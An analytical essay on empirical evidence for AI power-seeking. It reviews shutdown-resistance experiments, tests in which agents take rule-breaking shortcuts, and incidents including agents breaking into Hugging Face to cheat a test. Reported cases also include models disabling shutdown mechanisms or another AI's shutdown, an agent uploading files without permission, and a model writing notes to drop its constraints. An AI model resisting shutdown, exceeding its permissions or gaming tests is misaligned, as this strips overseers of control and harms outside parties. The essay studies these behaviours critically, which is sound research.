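Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 leading language models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command whenever they wanted the next one. Partway through, they received a warning that the next use of the command would shut the system down. A system counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable systems (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

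Instructions made a large difference. When the user told the systems to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

In July 2025, a team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* counted everything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only saved its work or looked around before complying. Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs.

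| What the user told Gemini | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model also complied fully. The team concluded that the systems had been trying to finish the job they thought mattered most, and that their behaviour was only weak evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade's own clarifications worked less well, including when the Google DeepMind team tried them, so compliance can depend on small differences in wording.

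In the discussion below the analysis, one participant distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a system resists shutdown because that would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has inclined it to preserve itself whenever it can. He thought the narrow kind and obedience to instructions explained all the results. Another participant replied that the narrow reasoning worried him because a system would only have to notice that the same reasoning applies to many other tasks to reach the general conclusion.

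The toy models support the second participant's interpretation, because their agents avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from doing things later. An agent that cares only about submitting its answers has no reason to resist once it has submitted them, and Gemini didn't resist. If Gemini had also had goals beyond the task, being replaced should have threatened those goals and given it a reason to resist, but the team found no sign of resistance in 1,000 runs. That is some evidence against hidden long-term goals, though Gemini may not have believed the threat.

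### When a shortcut becomes more useful

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues come closest to testing whether power-seeking depends on what an agent would gain from power. In May 2026, they published results for ten systems on seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running within a budget or submitting an analysis before a machine is decommissioned. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the controls that will end the job. The researchers ran every task under eight conditions and used software to check whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

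| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but under observation | 6 |
| As baseline, but with a vague policy | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

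The systems used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5 per cent, and the policy allowed it in 18 of those. The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that allowed the shortcut, where the systems took it 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't. Role-play and ambiguity don't easily explain that difference. Blocking the official route had an even larger effect, and in most runs where a system broke the rules, it had tried the official route first.

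Telling the agents that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut. An agent that reasons instrumentally should be more willing to break a rule when more is at stake, but only if breaking it makes success more likely. Here the shortcut could add almost nothing, because the official route was open and the agents completed nearly 99 per cent of tasks whenever it was. The result is therefore little evidence against instrumental reasoning. A better test would raise the stakes and block the official route at the same time.

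The results also differ from the behaviour of an agent that cares only about its task. Such an agent would take any shortcut it could find when the official route was blocked, but the systems took one in only 18 per cent of runs, and two Gemini systems accounted for two-thirds of those. GLM-5.1, a Chinese system, was 500 credits short and took the credits from another team, saying that the finance department would sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. Some systems may have failed to find a shortcut, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't use one in any of their 168 runs.

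Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini systems on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The systems took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 runs, as did giving them an official way to report that the route was blocked. So a system can respond to what it would gain from a shortcut and still give considerable weight to rules.

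The study provides less evidence about convergence across goals. Three of the seven tasks produced 85 per cent of the cases, and the shortcuts differed from task to task. Showing that systems with unrelated goals seek the same thing would require a further experiment.

### Do current systems still resist shutdown?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current systems in October 2026. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks, inserted a request to stop at one of ten points, and had each system continue from there. The system could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests, the systems failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers.

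The open-weight system Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, nearly 12 per cent on one benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. Doubts about authority can't explain all the failures, because 61 per cent of those in the developer sessions came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, checked a request and still asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

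One pattern fits the idea that systems resist for the sake of the task. Biyani and colleagues used six different requests, and the systems complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the work, so continuing would have achieved nothing. However, the request they obeyed least varied by setting, and in the developer sessions it was a direct "stop now". The usefulness of continuing therefore explains at most part of the resistance.

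Without the signature check, resistance rose to 48 per cent for Qwen on one benchmark and from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5. But some of this resistance may be sensible caution, because a system that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the systems read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. We therefore shouldn't count every refusal as an attempt to stay in operation.

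A March 2026 study by Elstner, Mia Hopman and others also found that, in realistic settings, AI systems almost never schemed to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which did so 3 per cent of the time in one of four settings. Prompts that the researchers wrote to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates of scheming, but prompts from commercial products rarely did. The high rates could mean that the systems were playing the part the prompt gave them, or that power-seeking appears once a system pursues a goal hard enough, as the toy models assume their agents do.

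### Behaviour the toy models don't predict

Some AI systems protect others from being shut down. In experiments described by Fortune (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when past interactions between the two had been positive. The researchers say they had not stressed the importance of completing any task, and it is hard to see how protecting the other system would have helped Gemini with its own work. An agent in the toy models would do this only if it valued the other system or expected something in return.

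Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that a system may instead acquire such tendencies from the characters it learns to imitate or from reinforcement learning, without reasoning that power would be useful. Taylor worries that a system good at hacking but bad at judging whole plans could carry out dangerous steps in a bid for power that has no chance of success. If he is right, the drawbacks that would deter a rational agent might not deter this system, and the toy models would fail to predict some power-seeking.

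### What were the break-ins for?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to an early account, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the agents were trying to cheat on the test and thought the company's servers might hold the answers.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR, a group that studies what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research investigated over six days and wrote a 91-page report. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Either way, they wanted the access for the sake of the test.

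NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) mentions further cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that its systems had hacked into three organizations during tests, and in September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, so that its browser could produce a citation. In another, an unreleased system wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. It may have done this to help complete some task, since fewer constraints leave more options, or it may have been imitating the many texts in which people try to talk chatbots out of their rules.

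One of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested that the problem might be simpler, in that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation is consistent with instrumental convergence, which has always held that an agent could seek dangerous means to a harmless goal.

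Arepo (2026) disagrees. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, he argues that people have used the term too loosely for it to have made meaningful predictions, and that even the best interpretation he can find is a poor guide to AI behaviour. He also argues that commentators have relied on it too readily in the Hugging Face case.

The incident supports part of the theory. The agents went beyond what anyone had authorized because they thought it would help with something else, and they did so without a scenario designed to provoke it. But these agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was much closer to their assigned task than it would be for an agent that calculates pi. The unauthorized upload is better evidence in this respect, because a citation has nothing to do with power, though the agent gained very little power from the upload. The 700 agents are also not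 700 independent confirmations, since they were working on the same kind of test and influencing one another.

### Single-minded agents or trained habits?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that AI systems in practice have diverged from the simple theoretical picture. He thinks the argument that AI will inevitably seek power rests on a hidden assumption that a system pursues one narrow goal in a clean, consistent way. Anthropic's researchers have found their systems to be psychologically much more complicated. He also said that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. He still regards power-seeking as a real risk, but he doesn't think it follows from incentives alone.

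One critic replied on an online forum that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, which we can observe in markets, biology and computer security, and that current systems don't reflect it because they aren't yet very powerful. The critic thought that an AI with no tendency to seek power would not be capable enough for what people want from it, and that if somebody did build one, somebody else could easily build a stronger one that had the tendency.

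Another participant defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would raise its chance of finishing a program, the participant argued, but training has shaped it to write code, not to maximize that chance, so it doesn't try to take over. The critic answered that such an agent might be possible, but that consistently choosing whatever works would be just as powerful.

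The critic is right that power can be useful whatever today's systems are like, but this is the easiest of Bostrom's claims to accept. The dispute is about whether the systems people build will seek power because it is useful. If the critic treats every capable system that doesn't seek power as still not capable enough, no observation of present systems could count against the critic's view. The view would be easier to test if the critic specified a level of ability. The critic could predict, for example, that agents able to run a research project for several months will seek unauthorized power more often than today's agents, even after equally careful training.

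Amodei's side can also point to a paper by Anthropic researchers, which Kinne (2026) describes in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*. The researchers gave AI systems the same problem many times and measured whether the wrong answers were consistent or scattered. As tasks became harder, the mistakes became more scattered, and the researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne objects that the method requires tasks with known correct answers, so it can't assess open-ended work. Also, a system that gives scattered answers to hard questions can still pursue access persistently when access would help, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done.

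### From present systems to a superintelligence

The experiments establish that trained systems, not only hypothetical optimizers, can resist shutdown or take resources because doing so helps with a task. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is good evidence for this mechanism. It is much harder to estimate from these experiments how often a superintelligence would behave this way.

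Published results are hard to interpret partly because researchers choose the scenarios. Suppose they try 200, and a system misbehaves 95 per cent of the time in one of them and never in the others. If they publish only that one, readers will see a rate of 95 per cent, although the average over all 200 is less than half a per cent. The published rate then reflects the choice of scenario more than the system's general behaviour. Looking for such scenarios is still worthwhile, because a system that handles a million different situations a day will meet some in which it misbehaves.

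Retellings can leave out even the scenario that researchers set up. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examines a popular story in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a visual puzzle and claimed to have impaired vision. GPT-4 did make up the excuse, but the transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and reminded it what to do when it lost track.

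Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of its quality and direction, not a probability. No study gave strong reason to think its results would carry over to real use. The evidence was weak even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They say weak evidence doesn't refute the theory, since the relevant behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

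Systems may also notice that they are in a test, which can make them behave worse. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once with the shutdown in the maths test, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Such failures were rarer when Gemini had been warned in advance, but it wondered this in 89 per cent of them. Suspecting a test can also make systems behave better. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear signs of suspicion in 1,680 runs, and in ten of those 11 cases the system didn't take the shortcut. They can't tell how often a system was suspicious without saying so.

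Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system can recognize the test and behave well. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would seize power if it could, and that safe systems always pass our test. If dangerous systems fail 80 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that this one is dangerous to about 2 per cent. If they usually recognize the test and fail only 1 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.9 per cent. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at recognizing tests, so its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence of safety than the same behaviour in a less capable system.

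We also can't simply extend a trend from existing systems to a superintelligence. In the Palisade experiment, the most capable systems resisted shutdown most, but in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 resisted much less than the smaller Qwen. Developers change how they train systems as they make them more capable, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare systems that differ in capability but have similar training and the same options.

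Even then, the agents' options would differ from a superintelligence's. Today's agents can take another team's credits or break into a company, but none has had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the case where Tarsney's theory is most predictive. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically. Researchers could give an agent a convincing imitation of such an opportunity, but the imitation would have to be more convincing for more capable agents.
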